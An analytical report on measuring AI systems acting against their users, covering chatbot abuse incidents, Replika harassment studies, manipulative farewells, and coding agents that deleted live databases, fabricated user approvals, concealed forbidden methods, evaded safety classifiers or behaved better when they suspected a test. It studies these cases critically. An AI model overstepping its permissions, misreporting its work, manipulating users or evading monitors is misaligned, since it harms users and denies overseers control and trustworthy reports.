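On November 13, 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the difficulties older adults face. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024), they had been discussing income after retirement, and the student had just asked Gemini to verify a fact. Gemini replied that the student was "a waste of time and resources" and a burden on society, and ended its message with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the message in full.

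Google said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses and that it was acting to prevent similar ones. This doesn't explain much, since the message was fluent and clearly addressed to the student. An anonymous post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, pointed out that the last prompt included stray text pasted from an online test, apparently about elder abuse. One guess is that Gemini continued the abusive theme of that text. Google could test this by running the same conversation thousands of times with and without the pasted text and comparing how often a threat appeared.

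### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI blamed these instructions and not the underlying model, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

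In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run experiments to find which of Grok's instructions were responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response." A third asked it to be engaging. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had earlier said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts. The two explanations are compatible, because hostile users can easily steer a model that is told to copy the tone of posts.

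xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new instructions. Its explanation is more convincing than Microsoft's or Google's because it came from experiments on the instructions themselves. Grok is a less clear example of hostility toward users, though, because an antisemitic post attacks Jews in general, whoever Grok happens to be answering.

### Yuanbao and a lawsuit against Google, 2026

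The clearest outbursts of 2026 came from Yuanbao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Tencent. In early January, a user asked it to fix and change code for a website. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that the chatbot insulted him twice within two hours and asked whether he couldn't debug the code himself. In EyeShenzhen's translation (2026), it also called him annoying and told him to get lost.

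Tencent checked its log and confirmed that the user had done nothing to provoke the abusive language from its Yuanbao assistant. It also ruled out human intervention and blamed a rare error in generating text, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). It promised technical upgrades to prevent similar incidents.

Six weeks later, on Lunar New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image and revised his request several times. Yuanbao replaced the greeting with an obscene insult about his mother. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reported that Tencent blamed abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions and said it had taken steps to correct the problem. Either January's fix had failed or the second insult had a different cause. In both cases the user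 had asked for repeated changes, and Yuanbao may have been imitating how exasperated people write when repeatedly asked to redo work.

In a more serious case, still unproven, Joel Gavalas sued Google in 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, alleging that Gemini coached him to suicide and drew him into an imagined war as an "armed operative". Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes Google's reply that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, since a model can recommend a hotline in one message and encourage a delusion in the next. If Jonathan believed the war was real, Gemini's messages also can't be excused as role-play he had agreed to.

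### Which causes have become rarer

Current chatbots probably copy users' hostility less than Bing did. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbot. If current models usually answered in kind, they would produce a huge number of hostile replies, and screenshots of them would be common. This evidence is indirect, because users who insult a chatbot may not bother to report its reply.

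Long conversations also now seem less likely to end in open hostility. Microsoft had to limit Bing chats to five questions, while the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied exchanged more than 20,000 messages each on average. The main danger in those logs was the chatbot agreeing too readily. But Yuanbao's second outburst shows that open hostility still happens, and the evidence that it has become rarer is mostly a lack of reported cases.

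There is no good reason to think that harmful instructions have become rarer. A developer can change a chatbot's instructions for every user overnight, and a mistake in them can affect a well-behaved model as easily as a badly behaved one. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders find such a mistake but doesn't prevent it.

OpenAI's measurements don't show a decline in hostility either. The measured rate of harassing text doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, though that category includes abuse that users asked for.

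### Sexual harassment and abuse by Replika

Two large studies have examined Replika, a companion app made by Luka. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews, then kept the 35,105 that a program classified as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240, leaving 800.

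The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of all the reviews, or 2.3% of the negative ones the researchers searched. Neither figure is the share of users Replika harassed, because most users don't write reviews. The 800 may also omit many complaints, since the researchers excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens, and people with a lot to report tend to write more.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described advances that continued after they objected. Another 106 described unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos. In 85, safety measures failed, for example when the chatbot flirted with a user who had chosen "brother" as its role. At least 21 reviewers identified themselves as minors.

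The timing suggests that Luka's decisions affected how often users complained. Complaints rose after Luka began letting Replika's characters send selfies, including erotic ones, around September 2022. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022. (The paper gives December 2023, but its data end before then.) They fell sharply after Italy's data protection authority intervened and Luka restricted sexual features. This is better evidence of a decline than a shortage of news stories, because it measures complaints as a share of all reviews. But it covers only one app, and Luka soon restored erotic role-play for some users.

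*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots. It found harmful behavior by Replika in 10,371 of them, or 29.3%. Sexual misconduct made up 16.3% of the harmful cases (about 5% of all excerpts), verbal abuse 6.4% (about 2%) and manipulation 3.5% (about 1%).

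Even 29.3% may be too high for this collection. The researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand and found harm in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o coded the other 33,390 and flagged about 30%. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so GPT-4o was probably stricter than the researchers. At the researchers' rate, the whole collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts.

The collection is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because people post conversations that shock, amuse or move them. Some users had given Replika imaginary weapons to see what it would do. The collection's "misinformation" category includes a false but not hostile claim that the French Open is a golf tournament.

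Zhang and colleagues distinguish harm that Replika started from harm that the user started. Replika is a perpetrator if it insults someone unprompted, and an instigator if it introduces a harmful activity such as drug use and encourages the user to join in. If the user starts the harmful behavior, Replika is a facilitator when it actively helps and an enabler when it approves or fails to object. Who started the harm doesn't determine whether Replika acted against its user. When one user wrote about jumping off a tall building, Replika replied "LETS DO IT!!!", which was plainly against that person's interests.

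Much of this evidence is old. For part of the period, Replika used versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were far less capable than current models.

### Manipulative replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In each trial, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or promised something to make them stay.

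| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average was 31.2% across all six apps and 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 50 of the replies from the other five apps (5%) used language of physical restraint or implied that the user needed permission to leave.

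These are rates per goodbye, and most conversations don't contain one. Goodbyes appeared in 11.5% of real conversations on Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If people said goodbye about as often on the other five apps, and the average rate of 37.4% applied, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. People who chatted for longer were more likely to say goodbye, so they would probably see more manipulation.

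The researchers then tested whether these messages work. For one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot and said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the apps' replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale:

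| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking longest, mainly by making them curious, and didn't make them significantly more likely to want to quit. Companies that judge a chatbot by how long people use it would therefore be tempted to keep it, and complaints probably wouldn't alert them to the problem. Staying an extra 82 seconds does little harm to someone who can easily leave, but the experiment couldn't show how such messages affect a lonely person who sees them every night. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Among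 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

### The model or the operator

An operator is a company that builds a product on its own or someone else's model. Some reviewers reported that Replika sent a blurred sexual image and then asked for a subscription to reveal it. In those cases the operator was very likely acting against the user, because a language model doesn't put a picture behind a paywall by itself. When Replika kept making advances after the user had said no, the fault could have been in the model, its training or its instructions.

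It is harder to tell why companion apps send manipulative replies when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how companies train their models, the instructions they write or an unintended side effect. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies, and commercial pressure could plausibly explain why the other five sent them. But Chai carried ads and still had the lowest rate of the five, so advertising alone doesn't explain the differences. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which users create. A character written as a jealous boyfriend may beg people to stay because that fits the role.

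Investigators could narrow down the cause of the manipulation by giving the same model the same conversations without the operator's instructions or the character's description. If the manipulation disappeared, the instructions or the description would be responsible. If it continued, they could compare the model with a version from before the operator trained it to hold users' attention. xAI ran the first kind of test on Grok's instructions, but outsiders usually can't run such tests on a commercial app.

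In all these cases the model acts against the user, and the user may not care who designed that behavior. Who designed it matters more for judging the model's own aims. In the experiment with 1,161 people, the chatbot sent messages that the researchers had picked in advance from the apps' replies, and these still kept people talking. A chatbot can therefore manipulate someone effectively without having any aim of its own.

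### Why famous cases don't give a rate

The number of famous cases depends on publicity as well as on how often models misbehave. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its model threatens the user in one of every 10 million. That is ten threats a day, or 3,650 a year. If only one became news, the public record would look the same as if the model had made a single threat all year and it had been reported, even though the true rate would be 3,650 times higher.

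Screenshots spread because they are shocking, funny or easy to quote, and Gemini's message to the student was unusually quotable. A user who receives a dull insult, or feels ashamed of the conversation, may never share it. Databases of AI incidents can miss these cases too, because they rely largely on reports.

### What a proper measure would require

Running a classifier on a random sample makes it possible to calculate a rate, but like OpenAI's harassment category, the classifier can mix attacks on the user with text the user asked for, such as a translation of an abusive email or a villain's lines for a school play. A poorly designed classifier could also count a user's own swearing as the model's.

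OpenAI's rate of harassing text for GPT-5.4, 63.4 per 100,000 replies, combines text that users requested with attacks on users, so the rate alone can't show which of the two has changed. Suppose, hypothetically, that of the 634 harassing replies in a million, users had requested 600 and the other 34 attacked the user. If requests for villains' dialogue and the like doubled, the total would rise to 1,234 with no increase in hostility. If attacks on users doubled instead, the total would rise only to 668, an increase of about 5% that could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

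A better classifier would record the target of the abuse and whether the user had asked for it. To do this, it would need the whole conversation, the operator's instructions and any description of the character the model was playing. It would also have to detect when a user withdraws consent, for example by writing "stop" during a violent game they started. But it shouldn't require an objection before counting a case, since some users just close the app.

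People would need to check its verdicts on role-play, jokes, quotations and translations, which are the likeliest sources of false flags.

Serious threats may be too rare to appear in a random sample. Since they tend to use explicit wording, a developer could screen all its traffic with a classifier that needs little compute, then have a more accurate one, or human readers where privacy rules allow, check the flagged messages.

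Manipulation would need a separate count. For farewells, the natural denominator is the number of times users try to leave. The audit's two coders agreed on nearly all the replies, which suggests that people can judge them consistently. Manipulation spread over weeks has no such obvious moment to check, so researchers would have to follow the same users over time.

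## Coding and computer-using agents that override their users

Agents leave better evidence than chatbots of whether they acted against their users. If Dana tells an agent to sort this year's invoices and leave last year's folder alone, the log contains both her instruction and every command the agent ran. A reader can compare the two without deciding whether a remark was manipulative or establishing facts about Dana's life that aren't in the log.

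But a rate is less informative for agents, because the damage from one bad action varies so much. Suppose one agent wastes an hour of a user's time, worth $50, in one task out of 1,000. Another misbehaves in only one task out of 100,000, but destroys $100,000 worth of data when it does. The second agent misbehaves a hundredth as often, yet costs its users an average of $1 per task, compared with five cents for the first.

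### What Anthropic found among its own staff

Anthropic runs an automated monitor on most of its staff's use of new models, including in Claude Code, its coding agent. The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. The monitor found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. All of them involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version.

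The table adds figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, and from the later cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each number is an upper limit.

| Model | Behavior | Fewer than, per million | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Clear cover-ups | 1 | Claude Code transcripts |
| Mythos Preview, mostly earlier versions | Attempts to get around restrictions | 100 | Completions |
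| Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Clearly dishonest behavior | 2 | Completions |
| Mythos Preview, all versions | Putting confidential material on pages outsiders could open | 2 | Completions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Getting around restrictions | 100 | Completions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reading more permission into instructions than they gave | 100 | Completions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fabrications that could affect security | 100 | Completions |
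| Opus 5 | Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions | 100 | Completions |
| Opus 5 | Misleading accounts of how it reached an answer | 100 | Completions |
| Fable 5.1 | Working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized | 100 | Completions |
| Fable 5.1 | Preparing to launch other agents without permission checks | 10 | Completions |

The figure for Opus 5, often shortened to "below 0.01%", is a share of monitored completions inside Anthropic, including some from evaluations. A completion is normally one output from the model. The share of tasks with a violation could be much higher, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions in a single task. At 100 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% would mean that about 1% of tasks contained a violation, if violations were independent. If tasks with any violations usually had ten, the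 share would be about 0.1%.

The Mythos Preview card also says that earlier versions did something they seemed to know was disallowed, and then tried to hide it, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. This upper bound is ten times the one for cover-ups, but the two don't conflict because they use different units and the lower one includes only clear cases.

Finding no cover-ups in the final version is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts without a cover-up to be confident that the rate was below one in a million. If the final version had produced 500,000 transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as six in a million, which is above the limit reported for its predecessors.

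The figures also don't show a trend. Every card reports the rate of getting around restrictions as less than 0.01%, which could mean once or 99 times in a million completions. Anthropic's comparisons are vague. It judged Mythos 5 about the same as Mythos Preview, Opus 5 about the same as Mythos 5, and Fable 5.1 probably somewhat better.

The limits also depend on what the monitor catches, and Anthropic reports them without the monitor's error rates. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the monitoring. Searches of logs can miss serious cases. When Anthropic searched in July 2026 for break-ins during cybersecurity tests, its first search missed one, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

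### How bad the counted cases were

The cards define severity mostly by example. For Opus 5's misleading answers, Anthropic counted those at least as bad as one specific case. In an evaluation, the model worked out an answer to a multiple-choice question, found that it wasn't among the options, and guessed which option the answer key contained. It then presented a calculation despite having worked out that the calculation led to a different answer.

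The category of getting around restrictions is much broader. For Mythos Preview, it includes many failed attempts, and Anthropic says none of the attempts it detected was subtle. Some may not have been against the user. For example, if a faulty security check blocks every command and the agent finds another way to do what Dana asked, she might welcome the workaround, though whoever installed the check would not.

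Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model posted a staff member's technical material on a public website, though that person had wanted it kept inside the company.

The most common kind of overriding, doing more than the user asked, has no measured rate. While training Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model often added fixes, tests and new files that the user had not requested. In one session, a user wanted only an explanation of some code. The model noticed a bug, considered asking first, and then fixed it without asking. It told the user and offered to undo the change, so the harm was slight. But for someone who encounters this every day, being overridden is a bigger problem than a rate of 0.01% suggests.

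### Deleted databases and invented permission

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when some queries came back empty, and that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

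Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, described a similar loss in April 2026. By his account, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem during routine work on a test system. It used an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the company's live data and recent backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken the rules it was given. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

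At Anthropic, a researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model stopped every similar evaluation on the server, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic describes the evaluations as costly but doesn't say how much of the work survived.

In one case, Fable 5.1 made up the user's permission. An experiment needed computing power that another job was using, and a check required the user's explicit approval before anything could be deleted. The model passed the check with a made-up quotation in which the user approved the deletion. The user had sent some form of approval after the model mentioned deleting the job, so this may have been partly a misreading. But Anthropic found that the quotation was false, and a safeguard gives very little protection if it relies on the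 agent to report what the user said.

In a similar case described in June's card, Mythos 5 fabricated a message in which the user confirmed a change to an experiment, then made the change. Pilot users inside and outside Anthropic also reported rare cases in which the model hallucinated that they had requested or approved a risky action.

The agents' own explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong. The Replit agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and there is no reason to trust it more about whether it had panicked. Breunig (2026) goes further in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, saying that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. An explanation can still be useful when it identifies something a person can check in the log, such as the file where the agent found a token.

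Agents sometimes give false accounts of their own misconduct. Although its instructions allowed only read-only actions, an earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to post a comment on a code-sharing site and falsely labeled the command a dry run. When a safeguard blocked the command, the model claimed the attempt was an accident. A classifier designed to flag only clear cases found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of training episodes. This rate doesn't measure ordinary use, but it is a good reason to check the log before believing a model's summary.

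### Zeal or a separate goal

Most of these agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish their tasks. Anthropic says it is fairly confident of this for Mythos Preview. The model got around restrictions most often when it lacked access that its task required or when a tool had broken. An agent that wanted access for other reasons would presumably also have sought it when its task didn't require it. During training, the model occasionally reached the internet against the rules, and in every case that Anthropic observed, it used the connection only to complete its task.

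Concealment is harder to explain this way. In one test, an earlier version of Mythos Preview came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method. Instead of admitting this, it worked out an answer separately and reasoned that the result shouldn't look too accurate. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during episodes like this and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, which suggests that the model internally represented its behavior as deceptive.

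An agent that deceives its user has begun working against them, though the deception doesn't prove that it has a separate goal. A person who cuts corners and hides it may also just want to get the job done.

An intermediate possibility is that the agent is trying to make its work look good. In one case, Opus 5 fetched a web page by a method its instructions ruled out, convinced itself that the rule didn't apply, and never told the user. Anthropic's reading of the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would see its actions, although this wasn't a training task and had no grader. Redwood Research's essay on models that try to appear successful describes similar behavior. This behavior looks like zeal when the user can check the result, but an agent trying to look good has no reason to do the work properly when the user can't.

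Investigators could separate these explanations by restarting the agent from just before the violation with one thing changed. Suppose Dana's agent deletes last year's folder because her disk is full:

- If it leaves the folder alone once it has a bigger disk, it was probably just trying to finish the task.
- If it still deletes the folder when there is plenty of space, it may have misunderstood her or it may want something else.
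- If Dana cancels the task and it goes on trying to delete the folder, zeal for the task is no longer a plausible explanation.
- If it behaves well only when it expects someone to inspect the folder, it probably cares about appearances.

Investigators would have to run each version many times, since the same agent may act differently on each attempt. They should also check whether the agent's violations on unrelated tasks serve the same goal, such as staying in operation. An agent with a separate goal would show that pattern, while an overzealous agent breaks whichever rule is in the way, so its violations should vary as much as its tasks.

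None of the four cards reports long-term strategic deception or overtly malicious actions. This is decent evidence against clumsy scheming, but the hardest agents to catch by monitoring transcripts would be those with a separate goal and the skill to hide it.

The immediate damage to the user is the same whatever the agent's reason. Lemkin's records were missing whether the agent had panicked, misunderstood him or wanted them gone. Keeping backups the agent can't reach, or denying it permission to delete a live database, would protect him in every case. Warnings are less dependable. The researcher's agent stopped everyone's evaluations despite specific warnings, and Anthropic found that telling models not to escalate their access during training didn't always work.

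The motive matters more for predicting how the risk changes as models improve. A better-behaved model can still do more damage if people trust it with more. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. If an agent overrides users because it is too eager to finish its task, the risk grows roughly with the access people grant. An agent with a separate goal might wait for more access before doing anything wrong, so its good record until then would be misleading.

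### From Anthropic's staff to customers

Customers' rates could be lower or higher than these. Anthropic's staff use unfinished versions of its models, which misbehave more, and the monitored traffic includes evaluations that may put the model under unusual pressure. But the staff are experts, and they have safeguards that many customers lack. In several of the Fable 5.1 cases, the attempt failed only because of auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier blocks dangerous commands. Without auto mode, a customer using the same model would have had the same rate of attempts but more damage.

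How often an agent meets an obstacle may matter more than either. Suppose that 1% of tasks at Anthropic run into missing permissions or broken tools, and the agent breaks a rule in 1% of those. That is one violation per 10,000 tasks. If 10% of tasks run into trouble on a small business's messier system, the same model would break a rule once per 1,000 tasks. Anthropic similarly warns that cover-ups may be more common in settings that give the model more occasion for them.

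Anthropic's own testing gives another reason for caution. The company spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use it as an agent. That check missed the most worrying behavior, which emerged only once staff were using the model for long, varied tasks. Customers' work is even more varied, so a public release could reveal behavior that did not appear during staff use.

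Tests are also becoming harder to rely on. In the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reports that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card has little information on whether this made the model behave better or worse.

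An outside experiment suggests that signs of being tested can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. Adding one line saying that the task measured agents' behavior cut this to 7%. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. Over a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models, but it sometimes misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognizes will make it look safer than it is for customers.

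Customer reports are mostly anecdotal. A small pilot of Mythos Preview with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. Outside users of Opus 5 complained that it invented data and sometimes did less than they asked. Social media posts describe many more cases, but there is no total number of tasks from which to calculate a rate.

In November 2026 some customers accused Claude of silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Breunig suggests they may have been seeing an overeager model making changes nobody wanted. But the customers had some reason for suspicion, because when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said in the system card that the model would give less effective help with certain kinds of AI development and that users would not be able to see this. After criticism, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send such requests to an older model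 and notify people using its apps.

If the original safeguard had stayed, a customer could have paid for an agent that secretly did worse work than it could. The agent would have been acting against the user, even though the goal was Anthropic's rather than its own. The customer's log would show only mediocre code, so the customer couldn't tell from it whether the cause was the safeguard, an honest failure or a scheming model.

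Companies that deploy agents could produce much better figures than these, because they know how often staff undo an agent's changes, restore a backup or reject a request for permission. The most useful rate would be the share of explicit prohibitions that agents break, since users had a particular reason to give those instructions. If one task in 100 includes an instruction such as "don't touch the live database", and an agent breaks such an instruction in one task out of 100,000, it breaks one prohibition in every 1,000, even though the rate across all tasks sounds negligible.

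## Counting incidents from public posts, databases and legal reports

Much of the public record of agents overriding their users comes from logs those users post online. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, searched the social network X for such posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. They found 698 incidents in which a model seemed to act against people's intentions, hide what it was doing, or both. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold during the study.

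### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misconduct or alarm (such as "sandbag" or "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. These are posts that might contain a relevant transcript, although the paper's abstract calls them transcripts.

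Claude Opus 4.6 then read each post, including any text in its images, and scored it from 0 to 9. Its instructions told it to mark down jokes, jailbreaks and ordinary hallucinations, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Many described the same event, and 112 were about a single agent that went on clearing out a user's inbox despite repeated orders to stop. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents:

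| Score | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor in scope or open to some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of something limited, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable covertness | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert misconduct | 0 |

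The scale combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the conduct, so it doesn't measure harm. Opus rated harm separately, on a scale from none to catastrophic. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic case and describe most of the harm as limited, minor or easy to reverse, though one coding agent erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and Opus's scores agreed well with their consensus. But the researchers had picked those posts to include examples of each behavior, so the test doesn't measure how often Opus gives an ordinary post a high score. If Opus wrongly gave a high score to one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about half of the 895 would be mistakes.

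### How many cases were both covert and misaligned

Scheming requires both covertness and misalignment, but a post could score 5 for either alone. The researchers don't report how many incidents had both, although Opus rated the two separately for every post. They conclude that scheming seems to happen in some cases, mainly as deception, but that it is hard to be sure about any particular case.

They list eight examples of strategic deception, most of them lies about work. One agent failed to start Claude Opus as the user had asked, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers, much as ChatGPT invented an escalation for Allan Brooks. These models apparently hid the truth to look competent or placate the user. In another example, Claude Code was acting on the user's behalf when it misled Gemini into transcribing a video that Gemini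 had refused to transcribe.

In the case that most resembles a hidden agenda, an agent recommended a design that would keep it at the center of the user's system. When the user challenged it, its reply attributed the recommendation to a "control bias". The case is similar to the example of the model that steers Dana toward records only it can read, but a chatbot's confession is weak evidence of a hidden agenda.

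The only incident that scored 8 began when a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, although its instructions didn't explicitly call for this. The agent's behavior was hostile and took several steps, but the post was public and targeted the maintainer rather than the agent's own user. None of the published examples clearly shows a model secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They are only a selection, so the remaining incidents could include a clearer case.

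The nonprofit METR keeps a smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 combine deception with going beyond the task. In five cases, the agent's deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs in any case. METR's own capability tests produced 18 of the cases and Anthropic's system cards are the source of 21, so the list mostly reflects what two organizations looked for and chose to publish.

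### Why 698 in 183,420 isn't a misbehavior rate

Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts that passed a lenient filter gives 0.38%, but this isn't a misbehavior rate. Searching for more words would probably have added more irrelevant posts and lowered the percentage, with no change in how any model behaved. Calculating a misbehavior rate would require the total number of tasks that models carried out, which can't be determined from posts on X.

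The 698 cases are also very unrepresentative. People post what is striking, and many professionals can't post logs from work. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026), so the count is much more informative about coding agents than about chatbots people confide in. As with complaints, users also have to notice a problem before they can report it.

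Some posts may be fake. Screenshots can be edited, unlike links to shared chats, and the researchers relied mainly on Opus to judge whether the evidence was plausible. Other posts may be honest misunderstandings, for example if the user forgot having given the agent permission earlier.

The count also still includes some duplicates. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents, although two of the posts were about the same deleted database, two were about the same erased code, and one was a round-up of several agents' failures. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, so it was almost certainly Jason Lemkin's, which Replit's agent deleted three months before the study period began. A few extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but there may be more, because the researchers checked only groups of three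 or more posts by hand. The software could also have merged separate incidents by mistake.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of cases is almost certainly higher than their count. They are very likely right, since unreported cases probably far outnumber the false and duplicate reports in it.

### Whether the 4.9-fold rise is real

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a change far too large to be chance. The researchers checked whether people were simply posting more about AI, but posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI only 1.3-fold, compared with 4.9-fold for incidents.

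They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth at about 47% a month. When they controlled for both kinds of post, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month. Over the 120 days between the midpoints of the first and last periods, the daily count would rise 4.8-fold at the higher rate and 2.6-fold at the lower one. More posting could therefore explain a good part of the increase, but not all of it.

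Neither control measures how much people were using agents, which is probably the more important factor. Several new coding models and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out during the study. If people gave agents 2.9 times as many tasks and became 1.7 times as likely to post about each failure, the incident count would rise 4.9-fold even if the models behaved as before. Agents also produce logs, which are better evidence than a user's description, so a shift from chatbots to agents would put more posts over the threshold of 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could be responsible for the increase.

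Press coverage was less careful. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes the Guardian describing a "five-fold rise in misbehavior", but the rise was in the number of credible posts about misbehavior. Bordoloi, writing for Sify, complains that the study relies on alarming language where it should rely on data. This is fair about the word "scheming", which the study's title uses for incidents that had to meet only half of the definition. It is less fair about the incidents themselves, since a log of an agent deleting files after being told to stop is worrying even if the behavior isn't called scheming.

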